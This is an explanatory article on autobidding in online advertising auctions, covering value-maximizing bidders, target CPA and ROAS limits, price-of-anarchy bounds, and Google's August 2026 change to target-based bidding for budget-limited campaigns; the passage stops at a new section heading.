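# When Delegated Bidding Algorithms Produce Outcomes Their Principals Would Reject

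## How advertisers hand their bidding to software

Autobidding means letting software bid in online advertising auctions. An advertiser gives the software, known as an autobidder, a goal and some limits, and it works out a bid each time an ad space comes up for sale.

Suppose an online florist advertises on Google Search. Whenever someone searches for "birthday bouquet", Google holds an auction for the ad space next to the results. The florist gives Google's software a budget of $500 a week and a target CPA (cost per action) of $10, rather than setting its own bid for each kind of search. The target is the average price it wants to pay for a conversion, meaning a sale or a sign-up. According to Google's *About Target CPA bidding*, the software estimates how likely a click is to end in a sale in each auction, using signals such as device, location and time of day, and bids accordingly. Some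 sales will cost more than $10 and some less. The software may enter thousands of auctions without anyone at the florist looking at any of them.

The autobidder is an agent in the economist's sense, meaning that it acts for a principal, here the florist. Such agents can all follow their instructions exactly and still collectively waste value or produce results their principals would not have chosen. The problem matters beyond advertising because AI agents have begun to bargain for people over ordinary goods. But the theory is best developed for advertising, largely because an advertiser's instructions are simple enough to write as a pair of inequalities.

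### Three layers

Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, divide the system into three layers. Advertisers, in the top layer, submit their limits. In the middle layer, each advertiser's autobidder chooses its bids. The bottom layer consists of the auctions, one for each search query. In their model, the advertisers move first, and the autobidders then adjust to one another until none could do better by changing its bids. If the florist lowers its target, every other advertiser's software may respond, so the florist cannot predict the effect of the change from its own bids alone. The paper assumes that the software settles quickly after each change, which is an idealization.

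Either an outside firm or the advertising platform can supply the software. When the platform supplies it, the same company runs the auction and bids in it for the competing advertisers. *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (2026) traces this arrangement to a time when platforms sold each keyword in its own auction, and the auctions and constraints became too numerous for advertisers to manage the bids themselves.

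Advertisers presumably want profit, but they have reasons to give the software budgets and averages instead. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) points out that firms often fix an advertising budget in advance and then try to get as much as they can for it. These limits are also easy to check afterwards. The florist can divide its bill by its number of sales, but to know whether the software had earned it the highest possible profit, it would have to work out what other bids would have brought in.

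*Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026) calls autobidding the prevalent way to manage campaigns in modern ad marketplaces. The available figures support this, though one measures advertisers and the other traffic. Google's *Demystifying automation* says over 80% of Google's advertisers use automated bidding, but the data date from March and April 2021. *Smoothness Meets Autobidding* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that autobidders manage more than 80% of online advertising traffic.

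Adalysis' *What's the most popular Google Ads bid strategy?* (2025) gives a more recent count, based on 16,825 search campaigns. Among ordinary campaigns that recorded conversions, only 9% used manual bidding, and some of those probably ran on the advertisers' own scripts. The most common strategy was to maximise conversions, followed by target CPA. In campaigns for an advertiser's own brand name, 80% used target CPA or the related target ROAS (return on ad spend). The sample comes from one vendor of campaign-management software, so the exact shares may not hold for Google as a whole.

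Advertisers' spending through Advantage+, Meta's automated campaign suite, passed an annual rate of $75 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land's *Meta profit drops 8% to $15.8bn as legal charges hit ad gains* (2026). Meta's advertising revenue for that quarter was $59.36 billion, so the suite accounts for roughly a third of it. Advantage+ also chooses audiences and placements, so the figure reflects delegation in general more than bidding.

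### The auction

Suppose a florist, a supermarket and a gift shop want the same click on "birthday bouquet". The florist's software bids $2.50, the supermarket's $1.50 and the gift shop's $1.20. The florist wins under either standard rule. In a *first-price auction* the winner pays its own bid, so the florist pays $2.50. In a *second-price auction* the winner pays the highest losing bid, so the florist pays $1.50.

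The pricing rule changes how an advertiser should bid. Suppose one click in five leads to a sale, and each sale brings the florist $10 before advertising costs. A click is then worth $2 on average. In a second-price auction, the florist's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so a florist that cares only about profit can do no better than to bid $2. Bidding more would add only clicks that cost more than they are worth, and bidding less would lose profitable clicks. Economists call such an auction *truthful*. A first-price auction is not truthful, because a florist that bids $2 and wins makes no profit. It should bid less, by an amount that depends on what the others will bid. Both rules matter in practice. Google moved its ad exchange, which sells display space on other companies' sites, to first-price auctions in 2019.

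Why, then, did the florist's software bid $2.50 for a click worth $2?

### What the software maximizes

The answer lies in the instructions. A *profit maximizer* maximizes value minus payment; the research papers usually call it a utility maximizer. A *value maximizer* wins as much value as its limits allow, and payment matters to it only through those limits. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by researchers at Google, set out both objectives along with the two limits that the literature studies most. Write V for the total value an advertiser wins across all its auctions and P for its total payments. The limits are:

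- the budget constraint, P ≤ B, where B is the budget;
- the return-on-spend constraint, V ≥ τP, where τ (tau) is the least value the advertiser will accept per dollar spent.

A profit maximizer chooses bids to maximize V − P, with V in dollars. A value maximizer chooses bids to maximize V within whatever limits its principal has set.

Target CPA is a return-on-spend constraint in which each conversion counts as one unit of value. The florist wants at least one sale for every $10, so τ is 1/10, and V ≥ P/10 means that P/V, the average cost of a sale, is at most $10. Target ROAS instead counts the revenue from each conversion, so an advertiser that wants $4 of revenue for each dollar of advertising sets τ at 4.

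The bid is high because both limits apply to totals. Suppose the florist can compete for two groups of clicks in second-price auctions, with the highest rival bid for each group as shown.

| Search | Clicks | Sales | Highest rival bid | Total cost | Cost per sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "birthday bouquet" | 100 | 20 | $1.50 | $150 | $7.50 |
| "flower delivery" | 100 | 20 | $2.40 | $240 | $12.00 |
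| Both | 200 | 40 | | $390 | $9.75 |

A profit maximizer would buy only the bouquet clicks and keep $50 (20 sales at $10, less $150). A value maximizer with a target of $10 per sale buys both groups. The delivery clicks cost $12 per sale, but the cheaper bouquet clicks bring the average down to $9.75, which is below the target. The software has to bid more than $2.40 to win the delivery clicks, so it bids $2.50. The florist ends the week with 40 sales and a profit of $10.

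The models treat the target as a ceiling, while Google describes its software as trying to keep the average cost equal to the target. The two usually lead to similar results for a value maximizer, because it keeps buying conversions until its average cost reaches the ceiling or there are none left to buy.

The florist's software bid $2.50 on both kinds of click, which is 1.25 times what each was worth. Bidding the same multiple of one's value in every auction is called *uniform bidding*, and it is the standard model of how autobidders behave. The software has to find only one number, the multiple. In practice, according to Aggarwal and colleagues, the software estimates the multiple from past data and keeps adjusting it as results come in. In a first-price auction, the same bids would have cost the florist $500, or $12.50 per sale, which is over its limit. To get all 40 sales there within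 the limit, the software would have to bid just over $1.50 for one group and just over $2.40 for the other.

### Equilibrium and lost value

So far the rivals' bids have stood still. Once every advertiser has an autobidder, each one's best bids depend on everyone else's, and theorists look for an *equilibrium*: a state in which no agent can do better on its own stated goal by changing only its own behaviour. In symbols, let b_i stand for all of agent i's bids, b_−i for everyone else's, and u_i for how well agent i does on its stated goal, with u_i set to minus infinity if it breaks a limit. The bids form an equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative b_i′,

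u_i(b_i, b_−i) ≥ u_i(b_i′, b_−i).

Theorems about the same auction can give different answers depending on whether an agent may switch to any bids or only to another uniform multiple.

To compare equilibria, one needs a measure of how much good the ads do. Simply adding up value would give too much weight to an advertiser that could make use of a million clicks but can pay for ten. The usual measure is *liquid welfare*, which caps each advertiser's share at what it is able and willing to pay:

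liquid welfare = the sum over all advertisers i of min(B_i, V_i/τ_i).

At the florist's target of $10 per sale, 40 sales come to $400. This is below its $500 budget, so the florist contributes $400 to the measure. Eighty sales would come to $800, but the budget would cap the contribution at $500. Aggarwal and colleagues also interpret the measure as the most revenue a seller could collect if it knew everything about the bidders.

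Liquid welfare depends on which advertiser gets which ad, but not on how advertisers and the platform divide the gain. The florist's 40 sales count for $400 whether it pays $390 for them or $200. The measure also takes τ from the instructions, so if the florist chose its target badly, liquid welfare includes that error.

The *price of anarchy* compares the best achievable liquid welfare with the liquid welfare of the worst equilibrium. Let x* be any allocation of ads that the advertisers' limits permit, and x(b) the allocation that results from the bids b. Then

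price of anarchy = the largest value of [max over x* of LW(x*)] / LW(x(b)),

where LW is liquid welfare and the search for the largest value runs over every possible market and every equilibrium b in it. A price of anarchy of 1 means that equilibrium never wastes anything. A price of 2 means that half the achievable value can be lost. Because it describes the worst case, it works as a guarantee about an auction rule and says little about what a typical market loses.

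### When a principal would reject the outcome

The florist's software was a *faithful agent*, meaning that it did as well as it could on the goal and limits its principal gave it. It found 40 sales at under $10 each, which is what the florist asked for. But the florist's *stated goal* (what it told the software to pursue, including the limits) may differ from its *real interest* (what it would want after seeing the outcome and the alternatives). The florist might well prefer 20 sales and $50 in profit to 40 sales and $10 in profit. A new shop trying to build a customer base, though, could reasonably prefer the extra sales, so one can't assume that the real interest is this week's profit.

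A principal can have good reason to reject an outcome even when its agent was faithful. Three tests identify such outcomes, and an outcome can meet one without meeting the others.

If the florist cares about profit, other instructions would have worked better. With a target of $8, the same software would have bought only the bouquet clicks, at $7.50 per sale, and the florist would have kept $50. This calculation holds the rivals' bids fixed, but in a real market their software would react to the new target. The proper comparison is therefore between the outcomes under the old and new instructions after everyone has readjusted. Alimohammadi and colleagues set up the question this way.

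One test of an outcome is whether all the principals would prefer another. Suppose the florist keeps winning searches on which a chocolate shop would sell more, while the chocolate shop keeps winning searches that suit the florist. If they swapped at the same prices, both would gain and the platform would lose nothing. The test has to take the platform into account because every advertiser likes paying less, so any price cut would otherwise pass. A price of anarchy above 1 suggests that such a swap may exist but does not prove it, because the allocation with the highest total value might leave one of the advertisers worse off unless somebody compensates it.

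A bidding program can faithfully do its best for the principal and still get a worse deal than a more capable program would. In a first-price auction, a program that predicts rivals' bids well might win the florist's bouquet clicks for $1.51 each, where a cruder one pays $2. The instructions and sales are the same in both cases, but with the cruder program the extra 49 cents per click goes to the platform. The florist therefore has reason to complain, even though no value is lost overall.

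If a seller would accept anything above $40 for a used bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $100, any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. Every dollar one of them gains comes from the other, so whatever price their agents settle on, someone can wish for a better one. A buyer who pays $90 and would have preferred $50 therefore has a case against the arrangement only if different instructions or a more capable agent would have lowered the price, or if the agents missed another deal, perhaps a later pickup at a lower price, that both people would have liked more.

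## Google's August 2026 change to target-based bidding

In August 2026 Google changed how its software bids for advertisers that run out of budget. Many of their campaigns had been getting conversions for well under the target CPA, and the new software lets the average cost per conversion rise towards the target. Google announced the change in June in *Bidding and Budgeting Updates to Scale Your Growth*. The rollout ran from 17 to 27 August, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google's August 17 Target-Based Bidding Update Finished August 27*.

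The change applies to campaigns that have a target CPA or target ROAS and that Google labels "Limited by budget". According to Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies*, Display and Hotel campaigns already worked the new way, while app campaigns and some video campaigns keep the old behaviour. The change affects most other types, including Search and Shopping.

In Google's example, a campaign with a target of $10 per conversion has been getting conversions at $5. If the advertiser does nothing, the cost will move closer to $10. To keep paying about $5, the advertiser has to lower the target to $5. From 6 July, Google offered a Bid Target Adjustment Tool, which shows recent results beside the current target and lets the advertiser replace the target with one click. Google does not change targets or budgets itself.

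In Google's *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies*, the company says that the change will not directly raise an advertiser's spending. That can be true while the advertiser loses a great deal. As simple arithmetic, for a campaign that spends all of a $1,000 budget:

- at $5 per conversion, $1,000 buys 200 conversions;
- at $10 per conversion, $1,000 buys 100.

### Why campaigns had beaten their targets

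Suppose the florist's weekly budget were $150 instead of $500. To get the most sales from $150, the software would have to buy the cheapest sales first. Those come from the bouquet clicks, at $7.50 per sale, which would use up the whole budget. The florist would then beat its $10 target without having planned to.

Aggarwal and colleagues give a bid formula that covers this case in second-price auctions. Let v be the value of a click, measured here in expected sales (0.2 for the florist), p the price of the click, and T the target CPA. Each limit also has a *shadow price*, which is the extra value the software could win if that limit were slightly looser. Call these α_B for the budget and α_T for the target, both in sales per dollar. A click is worth buying if

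v + α_T(Tv − p) − α_B·p ≥ 0.

The first term is the value of the click itself. The second is its effect on the average: a click that costs less than the target allows makes room for a dearer one elsewhere, and a click that costs more uses up that room. The third is what the same money could have bought in other auctions. The software should bid the highest price at which the inequality still holds, which is

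b = v(1 + T·α_T) / (α_T + α_B).

The survey writes τ where this formula has T. Elsewhere it uses τ for the inverse, as in the constraint V ≥ τP.

When a limit has slack, loosening it gains nothing, so its shadow price is zero. With $150 to spend, the florist's software spends its whole budget while its average is still under the target. Then α_T = 0 and the formula becomes b = v/α_B, which doesn't include the target, so raising the target from $10 to $50 wouldn't change any bids. If α_B is 0.1, the bid is $2, which wins the bouquet clicks at $1.50 and loses the delivery clicks at $2.40.

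Vallaeys points out in *Google Is Making Smart Bidding More Obedient* that a single algorithm, using the same formula, can make budget-limited campaigns behave differently from others, depending on which limit it reaches first. Greg Finn, a podcast host, had objected to Google's account of the change. Google's Ads Liaison, Ginny Marvin, said that budget-limited campaigns would now behave as other campaigns already did, and Finn concluded that Google must have been running two different systems or that the explanation was false.

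All of this is a research model, and Google has not published the mechanism behind the August change. It has described some possible effects. Campaigns may enter different auctions than before, according to answers in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Video Q&A On August 17 Bidding Update* (2026), and Google warns on its help page that traffic may shift between channels in campaigns that run on several. Vallaeys, whose company Optmyzr sells Google Ads management software, reports that Marvin also said bids, click prices and the mix of searches may change. Vallaeys suggests four ways the software might produce the result: higher bids, a different choice of auctions, different timing of spending, and a different split between channels such as Search and YouTube.

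### Ceiling or aim

When the budget is tight, it matters a lot whether the target is a ceiling, as in the model, or an average to aim for, as Google describes it. If the advertiser meant a ceiling, software that spends $1,000 on 100 conversions is not serving the advertiser faithfully when it could have bought 200 without exceeding the budget or the target.

Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Makes Changes To Bidding For Campaigns Limited By Budget* (2026) reproduces comments in which Marvin repeated Google's reading. If $10 is an aim, the old software missed it by coming in below $10.

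Some advertisers had treated their target as a ceiling. In *Google's August 17 Bidding Change*, Bharadwaj describes a client who wanted conversions for between $30 and $50, set the target at $50 as an upper limit, and was getting them for $35. Asked whether the cost would now rise, Marvin replied that the campaign would perform more consistently towards $50, and that the client should enter $35 to keep the cost where it was.

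The cost per sale could rise while spending stays the same if, for example, the software bid as though the budget were ample. The florist's software would then bid $2.50 for every click and win both kinds as they came along. At an average of $9.75 per sale, its $150 would run out after about 15 sales, compared with 20 under the old software.

Google wants this change because predictable costs make planning easier. Under the old behaviour, a florist that raised its budget from $150 to $390 would have seen its average cost per sale rise from $7.50 to $9.75, because the extra sales cost $12 each. If it had assumed every sale would cost $7.50, it would have expected 52 sales and got 40. Under the new behaviour, the cost per sale should stay about the same as the budget grows.

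Search Engine Journal's *Google Clarifies Smart Bidding Update After Advertiser Concerns* (2026) relays a more dramatic example from Aaron Levy of Optmyzr. A campaign pays $8 per conversion against a target of $12, the advertiser doubles the budget, and the cost per conversion jumps to $16. Taken literally, this can't be the normal case, because spending twice as much at twice the price buys no extra conversions, and $16 exceeds the target. The model does predict a smaller version of this unexpected rise in cost.

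However, Google gets this predictability by making each sale cost as much on a small budget as on a large one. An advertiser can avoid that by lowering its target, and the change should take effect quickly. *Google Ads PM says target or budget changes cause no learning period* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a Google product manager said in October that bids on steady campaigns scale in proportion to the new target. For an advertiser that had forgotten about an old target, Google's advice to review it seems right to me.

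Other advertisers had deliberately paired a loose target with a tight budget. Bharadwaj quotes Joey Bidner, a freelance campaign manager who ran some of his best accounts this way to give the software room to explore. Rob Johnston, a consultant, objected that a target copied from recent results reflects only the conditions at that time. If rivals start bidding more and conversions at $5 become scarce, a campaign with a $5 target loses volume until somebody raises the target, whereas the old combination adjusted by itself.

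Google offers these advertisers another strategy, Maximize conversions, which spends the whole budget without a target. In the survey's model this is the budget-only formula again, so it should come close to the old behaviour. But it has no ceiling on the cost per sale, so if clicks became so expensive that each sale cost $30, the software would keep buying until the budget ran out.

### Results after the rollout

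Smarter Ecommerce (smec), a firm that manages Google Ads for retailers, measured the effect on campaigns it can access. Its mid-September data, which Schwartz (2026) reported in *Data On Google Ads August 17 Bidding Update*, showed click prices rising for budget-limited campaigns. Mike Ryan of smec added that a sizable number of cheap clicks had become available to everyone else.

By October, smec had found that the median budget-limited campaign went from beating its ROAS target by about 20% to roughly meeting it within three weeks, according to Rijo (2026), in *Budget-limited campaigns lost their 20% ROAS surplus in 3 weeks, smec finds*. At one British homeware retailer, the price of a click rose from about 17p to 27p in a week. Ryan and his co-host on smec's podcast concluded that Google had diagnosed the problem correctly and that the change had the effect Google described, but much faster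 than advertisers had been led to expect.

If spending stays constant, going from 20% above a ROAS target to exactly on it reduces revenue from the ads by about 17% (1/1.2 is 0.83). That is a serious loss for a retailer with thin margins, but much smaller than the halving in Google's example. The data come from one firm's retail clients. The podcast hosts also think some unaffected competitors raised their own ROAS targets, so prices may have moved partly because advertisers reacted to the news.

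Other campaigns bought the clicks that budget-limited campaigns stopped buying. Kirk Williams, an advertising consultant, asked whether the data meant that Google had improved the system for everyone except the budget-limited accounts, and Schwartz said yes. I don't think click prices alone are enough to support that conclusion.

 It depends on whether the new winners sell more from those clicks than the old ones did, and click prices cannot settle that.

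### Average and marginal cost

A tight budget could also stop the software from buying conversions at a loss. Suppose a conversion is worth $10 to a firm, which sets its target at that amount. It can get 100 conversions at $4 each and 50 more at $16 each.

| Conversions bought | Total cost | Average cost | Value | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $400 | $4 | $1,000 | $600 |
| 150 | $1,200 | $8 | $1,500 | $300 |

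With an ample budget, the software buys all 150 conversions because their average cost of $8 is under the target. But the last 50 cost $800 and bring in $500. Their *marginal cost*, the cost of each additional conversion, is $16, which the firm won't see if it looks only at the average. With a budget of $400, the old software would have stopped at 100 conversions and earned the firm twice as much profit.

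A lower target helps, but the firm needs to know market prices to choose the right one. With a $5 target, the software would still buy about nine of the $16 conversions, because the cheap ones keep the average within the target. A $4 target would exclude all the $16 conversions, but if the price of the cheap ones then rose to $4.50, the software could buy nothing. An instruction never to pay more than $10 for any one conversion would get the 100 cheap ones at either price.

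### Why firms use targets anyway

Aggarwal and colleagues informally explain why a profit-seeking firm would choose a target. In their account, one department decides how much to spend and another runs the campaigns, and their goals differ slightly. To limit the risk, the first department tells the second to win as much value as it can within clear limits. *Truthfulness with Value-Maximizing Bidders* (Fadaei and Bichler, 2016) also attributes value maximization in business to principal-agent relations inside the firm.

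Budgets make this worse because groups that underspend often get a smaller budget in the next cycle, as *Mechanism Design for Value Maximizers* (2016) notes. In the example above, a marketing team that stopped at 100 conversions would earn the firm an extra $300. But it would also report a third fewer sales and leave $800 unspent, which it might not get again next year. The software may do what the marketing team wants while the team's goal differs from the firm's.

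Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world*, found that even a firm with no such internal divisions has a reason if it does not trust the seller. In their model, the seller first announces a second-price auction with a reserve price, the lowest price it will accept. The advertiser then submits either a target or a limit on the price of each conversion. The seller can then change the reserve price before the auction runs.

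If the same firm submits a limit of $10 per conversion, the seller knows that it will pay up to $10 for each one. The seller can raise the reserve to $10, and the firm pays $1,000 for conversions that would have cost $400. If the firm instead submits a target average of $5, the software buys about 109 conversions and the seller collects about $545. Raising the reserve to $5 would then make the cheaper conversions cost $5 each, so the software couldn't buy any of the $16 ones without exceeding the target, and the seller's revenue would fall to $500.

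Mehta and Perlroth prove a general version of this for a single bidder, where the seller's best reserve is zero. They also show that with several bidders, an advertiser who distrusts the seller still prefers a target, provided the seller can adjust the reserve for each bidder and query. In the single-bidder model, an advertiser who trusts the seller does equally well either way. Mehta and Perlroth, who work at Google, add that repeated dealings and outside audits can also protect advertisers in practice.

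Their argument supports only a well-chosen target. In the single-bidder model, the advertiser pays exactly its target on average, so it makes no profit if it sets the target at the full value of a conversion.

### Sales the ads did not cause

So far every conversion has counted as a sale the firm would otherwise have missed. But Google credits an ad with a conversion when somebody clicks it and then buys, and some of those people would have bought anyway. If a firm spends $1,000 on a campaign that gets 100 conversions, and 40 of those buyers would have bought without it, the firm has paid $16.67 for each additional sale, not $10.

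In the best-known test of this, published in 2015, the economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found that when eBay stopped buying ads on searches for its own name, almost all the lost clicks came back through the free search results. eBay also switched off its other Google search ads in some regions of the United States, and sales there barely changed. Those ads did bring in new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on people who already shopped at eBay regularly. A small, little-known florist would probably gain more from its ads than eBay did.

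A target CPA does not distinguish between these cases. A regular customer who searches for the florist by name is likely to buy, so the software will bid high for that click. Stemen (2026), in *Your Google Ads Account Is Hitting Its Targets*, lists repeat buyers and weak sales leads among the reasons a business can meet its targets without growing.

This complicates the case against Google's change. If many of the cheap conversions came from people who would have bought anyway, a drop in conversions overstates the campaign's loss. The more expensive auctions might bring in new customers, or they might equally bring in people who click and never come back. Vallaeys therefore advises advertisers to check profit, new customers and the sales their ads caused, as well as whether the campaign hit its target.

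### When the seller owns the bidder

Google runs the auction, supplies the software that bids in it and reports the results. Poulain, in *Google's Bidding Change Proves Agentic Advertising Has An Agency Problem*, argues that advertisers have wrongly come to think of such software as an impartial employee. In Poulain's view, a company that earns more when advertisers spend more has less reason to keep getting them results for $5 when its software is allowed to spend $10. Poulain is an executive at an advertising agency, and agencies compete with the platforms' automation to manage campaigns.

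Google gave two months' notice, described the unfavourable example itself and built a tool for avoiding that outcome. An affected campaign with a fixed budget pays Google no more than before, but its budget now buys fewer clicks, and Google can sell the clicks it no longer buys to other advertisers. Google's total revenue could therefore rise even if no budget-limited advertiser spent more. Some of those advertisers may also raise their budgets to win back lost sales, and Google's help page recommends a daily budget comfortably above average spending. Neither possibility shows that Google made the change to increase its revenue, which smec's figures do not cover.

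The conflict of interest also makes Mehta and Perlroth's result less reassuring for advertisers. In their model, the seller can change the reserve price, but the bidding software always buys as many conversions as the target permits. In August, Google changed the software and kept the auction rules the same. A florist with a $10 target and a tight budget had to trust Google on how the software would apply those two numbers, and Google changed how it applied them even though the florist's instructions stayed the same.

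## Two bidders that meet their goals and waste almost half the value

Autobidders can waste value even when nobody changes the software and each one does what its advertiser asked. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019) proved in *Autobidding with Constraints* that in second-price auctions the loss can come arbitrarily close to half of the achievable value but can't exceed half.

### The two-slot example

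A version of their example with round numbers has two advertisers and two ad slots, each sold in a separate second-price auction. Both advertisers use value maximizers and require at least $1 of value for every $1 spent, and neither has a budget limit. Advertiser 1's software bids 11 times the advertiser's value for each slot, while advertiser 2's software bids exactly the advertiser's value.

| | Slot A | Slot B |
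|---|---|---|
| Value to advertiser 1 | $100 | $10 |
| Value to advertiser 2 | $0 | $100 |
| Advertiser 1's bid | $1,100 | $110 |
| Advertiser 2's bid | $0 | $100 |

Advertiser 1 wins both slots. It pays nothing for slot A, which nobody else wants, and $100 for slot B. It gets $110 of value for $100, so it meets its limit.

The bids are an equilibrium because neither agent can do better on its stated goal. Advertiser 1 already wins everything for sale. Advertiser 2 wants only slot B, which is worth $100 but would cost it $110, and it has no bargain elsewhere to bring its average back within the limit.

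Advertiser 1 gets slot A for free, which leaves it $100 under its limit. Its software uses up most of that room by paying $100 for a slot worth $10 to it. The firm in the previous section bought conversions at a loss because of the same gap between average and marginal cost. Here the gap also shuts out an advertiser that values the slot ten times as much.

If both advertisers had used profit maximizers, each would have bid its true values, because a second-price auction is truthful.

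| | Value maximizers | Profit maximizers |
|---|---|---|
| Slot A | Advertiser 1, for $0 | Advertiser 1, for $0 |
| Slot B | Advertiser 1, for $100 | Advertiser 2, for $10 |
| Total value | $110 | $200 |
| Advertiser 1's profit | $10 | $100 |
| Advertiser 2's profit | $0 | $90 |
| Seller's revenue | $100 | $10 |

The value maximizers produce $90 less value than was achievable, a loss of 45%. The two advertisers together lose $180 in profit. Half of that goes to the seller, and the other half is the $90 of value that was never produced.

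Advertiser 1's agent did well by its assigned goal, winning $110 of value instead of $100. But if advertiser 1 cares about profit, it gave the wrong instruction. If it had required $2 of value per $1 spent, its agent could not have afforded slot B, and the advertiser would have kept a profit of $100. Advertiser 2 cannot improve its result by changing its instruction, because it can win slot B against a bid of $110 only by losing $10.

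Another outcome would also give both advertisers more profit and the seller more revenue. If advertiser 1 paid $10 for slot A and advertiser 2 paid $95 for slot B, the advertisers would make $90 and $5, and the seller would collect $105.

The waste gets closer to half as slot B becomes worth less to advertiser 1. If slot B were worth only $1 to advertiser 1, the advertiser could bid 101 times its values, win both slots for $100, and still meet its limit. Total value would then be $101 out of a possible $200.

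This outcome also depends on slot A being cheap. If a third advertiser bid $20 for it, advertiser 1 would need $120 to hold both slots and would have to give up slot B.

### A better equilibrium that may not last

The same market has an equilibrium with no waste. If advertiser 2 bids $120 for slot B and advertiser 1 bids its values, advertiser 2 wins slot B for $10. To win slot B, advertiser 1 would have to pay $120 for a total of $110 in value, which breaks its limit. Each advertiser has the slot it values most, and neither can do better by changing its bids.

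Which equilibrium the market reaches depends on what the software does when it is under its limit. In the good equilibrium, advertiser 1 pays nothing for $100 of value, so software that raises its bids whenever it is under its limit will keep raising them. Advertiser 1 still pays nothing while it is losing slot B, but each increase raises the price advertiser 2 pays. Once advertiser 1's bid passes $100, advertiser 2 can no longer keep the slot within its own limit and has to lower its bid. Advertiser 1 then wins slot B, and the market ends up in the wasteful equilibrium.

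*Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of equilibrium that builds in this behaviour. An autobidder with room left under its limit must bid at the highest multiple the model allows. If that maximum is large, only the wasteful outcome of the two-slot example meets the definition, because the good equilibrium requires advertiser 1's software to stop raising its bids once higher bids no longer win it anything more.

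Starting points can also affect the outcome. The survey by Aggarwal and colleagues describes a case in which two bidders using simple bidding algorithms reach one of two stable equilibria, depending on their initial multiples. With three bidders, the bids can cycle forever, even though an equilibrium exists.

### Why at least half of the value survives

A short proof shows that the loss can't exceed half. Suppose again that no advertiser has a budget and that each requires at least $1 of value per $1 spent, so liquid welfare equals total value. Suppose also that every advertiser bids at least its value for every slot. Let V be the total value the advertisers win, P their total payments, and OPT the total value if each slot went to the advertiser that values it most.

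1. Some slots go to the advertiser that values them most. These contribute as much as they do to OPT, so their part of OPT is at most V.
2. Other slots go to the wrong advertiser. The advertiser that values such a slot most bid at least its value and still lost. The winner pays the highest losing bid, so the price is at least as high as the value the loser would have got. The part of OPT that comes from these slots is therefore at most P.
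3. Each advertiser pays no more than the value it wins. Adding this up over all advertisers gives P ≤ V.

Together these steps give

OPT ≤ V + P ≤ 2V.

In the two-slot example, the first step covers slot A, the second covers slot B, and the inequality becomes 200 ≤ 110 + 100 ≤ 220.

The argument needs one more step for budgets, because an advertiser that is short of money may have to bid below its values. Such an advertiser spends its whole budget, which is the most it can contribute to liquid welfare, so no other allocation could increase its contribution. Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) prove the bound for any number of limits at once, such as a target CPA combined with a cap on the average price of a click.

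In a second-price auction, it is reasonable to assume that advertisers with money to spare bid at least their values. If an advertiser bidding below its value raises its bid to that value, any extra slots it wins cost no more than they are worth. Each one adds value and leaves at least as much room under the limit as before.

Without the assumption, there is no guarantee. Suppose only slot B is for sale, advertiser 1 bids $1,000 for it, and advertiser 2 bids nothing. Advertiser 1 gets the slot for free, although it is worth only $10 to it. Advertiser 2 can't outbid advertiser 1 because winning would cost $1,000. This is an equilibrium that produces a tenth of the achievable value, and the fraction shrinks if the slot is worth less to advertiser 1. It exists only because advertiser 2 bids too low. If advertiser 2 bid $100, advertiser 1 could not afford to win.

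The three steps don't assume that the bids are in equilibrium. They require only that bids are at or above value and that the limits hold, so the guarantee applies even if the bids never converge. The survey by Aggarwal and colleagues reports similar guarantees for particular learning algorithms, including one that doesn't require convergence.

### Other auction formats

In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so the second step needs a different argument. Deng, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World*, start from the fact that an advertiser can always bid exactly its values, which meets its limit because it then pays exactly what its slots are worth. In equilibrium it must do at least this well. For any slot, either that bid would win it for the advertiser that values it most, or someone else has bid more than that advertiser's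 value and the seller collects the higher bid. Every slot's full value is therefore counted either in the value won or in the payments, so the bound is again 2. Unlike the second-price proof, this one depends on equilibrium.

The worst-case example is even starker than the two-slot one. In round numbers, one advertiser gets a slot worth $100 for nothing, then pays $100 for a second slot that is worth nothing to it and $99 to its rival. A value maximizer has no reason to avoid this, because the payment stays within its limit. The result holds for any bids the software chooses, but uniform bidding improves the guarantee for first-price auctions.

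Deng and colleagues also studied markets that mix value maximizers with profit maximizers. They state their figures as fractions of the best achievable value, but this section gives them as prices of anarchy.

| Bidders | Second-price | First-price |
|---|---|---|
| Only value maximizers | 2 | 2 |
| A mix of both | 2 | about 2.19 |
| Only profit maximizers | 1 | about 1.16 |

The second-price figures again assume that nobody bids below value without reason. In a first-price auction, profit maximizers routinely bid below their values. A value maximizer can therefore take a slot from one of them for less than the slot is worth to that bidder, which helps explain why the mixed market has the weakest guarantee in the table.

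Many auctions sell several positions on a page at once, and the higher ones get more clicks. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, or VCG, extends the second-price rule to this case by charging each advertiser for the value, measured by bids, that the others lose because of its presence. VCG's price of anarchy is also 2. The simpler generalized second-price auction ranks advertisers by bid and charges each one the next-lower bid for every click. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023) proved in *Efficiency of the Generalized Second-Price Auction for Value Maximizers* that this auction's price of anarchy has no upper limit.

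Suppose the top position gets 100 times as many clicks as the second. It is worth $100 to advertiser 2 and $1 to advertiser 1, and the second position is worth a hundredth as much to each. Advertiser 1 bids the equivalent of $150 for the top position. Advertiser 2 bids 50 cents and takes the second position for nothing, since nobody bids below it. Advertiser 1 pays only 50 cents. Advertiser 2 would have to pay $150 to move up to a position it values at $100. The advertisers get $2 of value in total, but would get about $100 if they swapped positions.

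The proof fails because advertiser 1's price no longer reflects what advertiser 2 has lost. The low bid also can't always be dismissed as a mistake, as it could in a second-price auction. Taking a cheap lower position may leave an advertiser more room under its limit for other auctions than buying an expensive top one.

Deng and colleagues think the extreme case is unlikely in practice, because it requires a second position that gets almost no clicks compared with the first. They show that the guarantee improves as clicks fall off more gradually down the page.

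### Advertisers that sell many products

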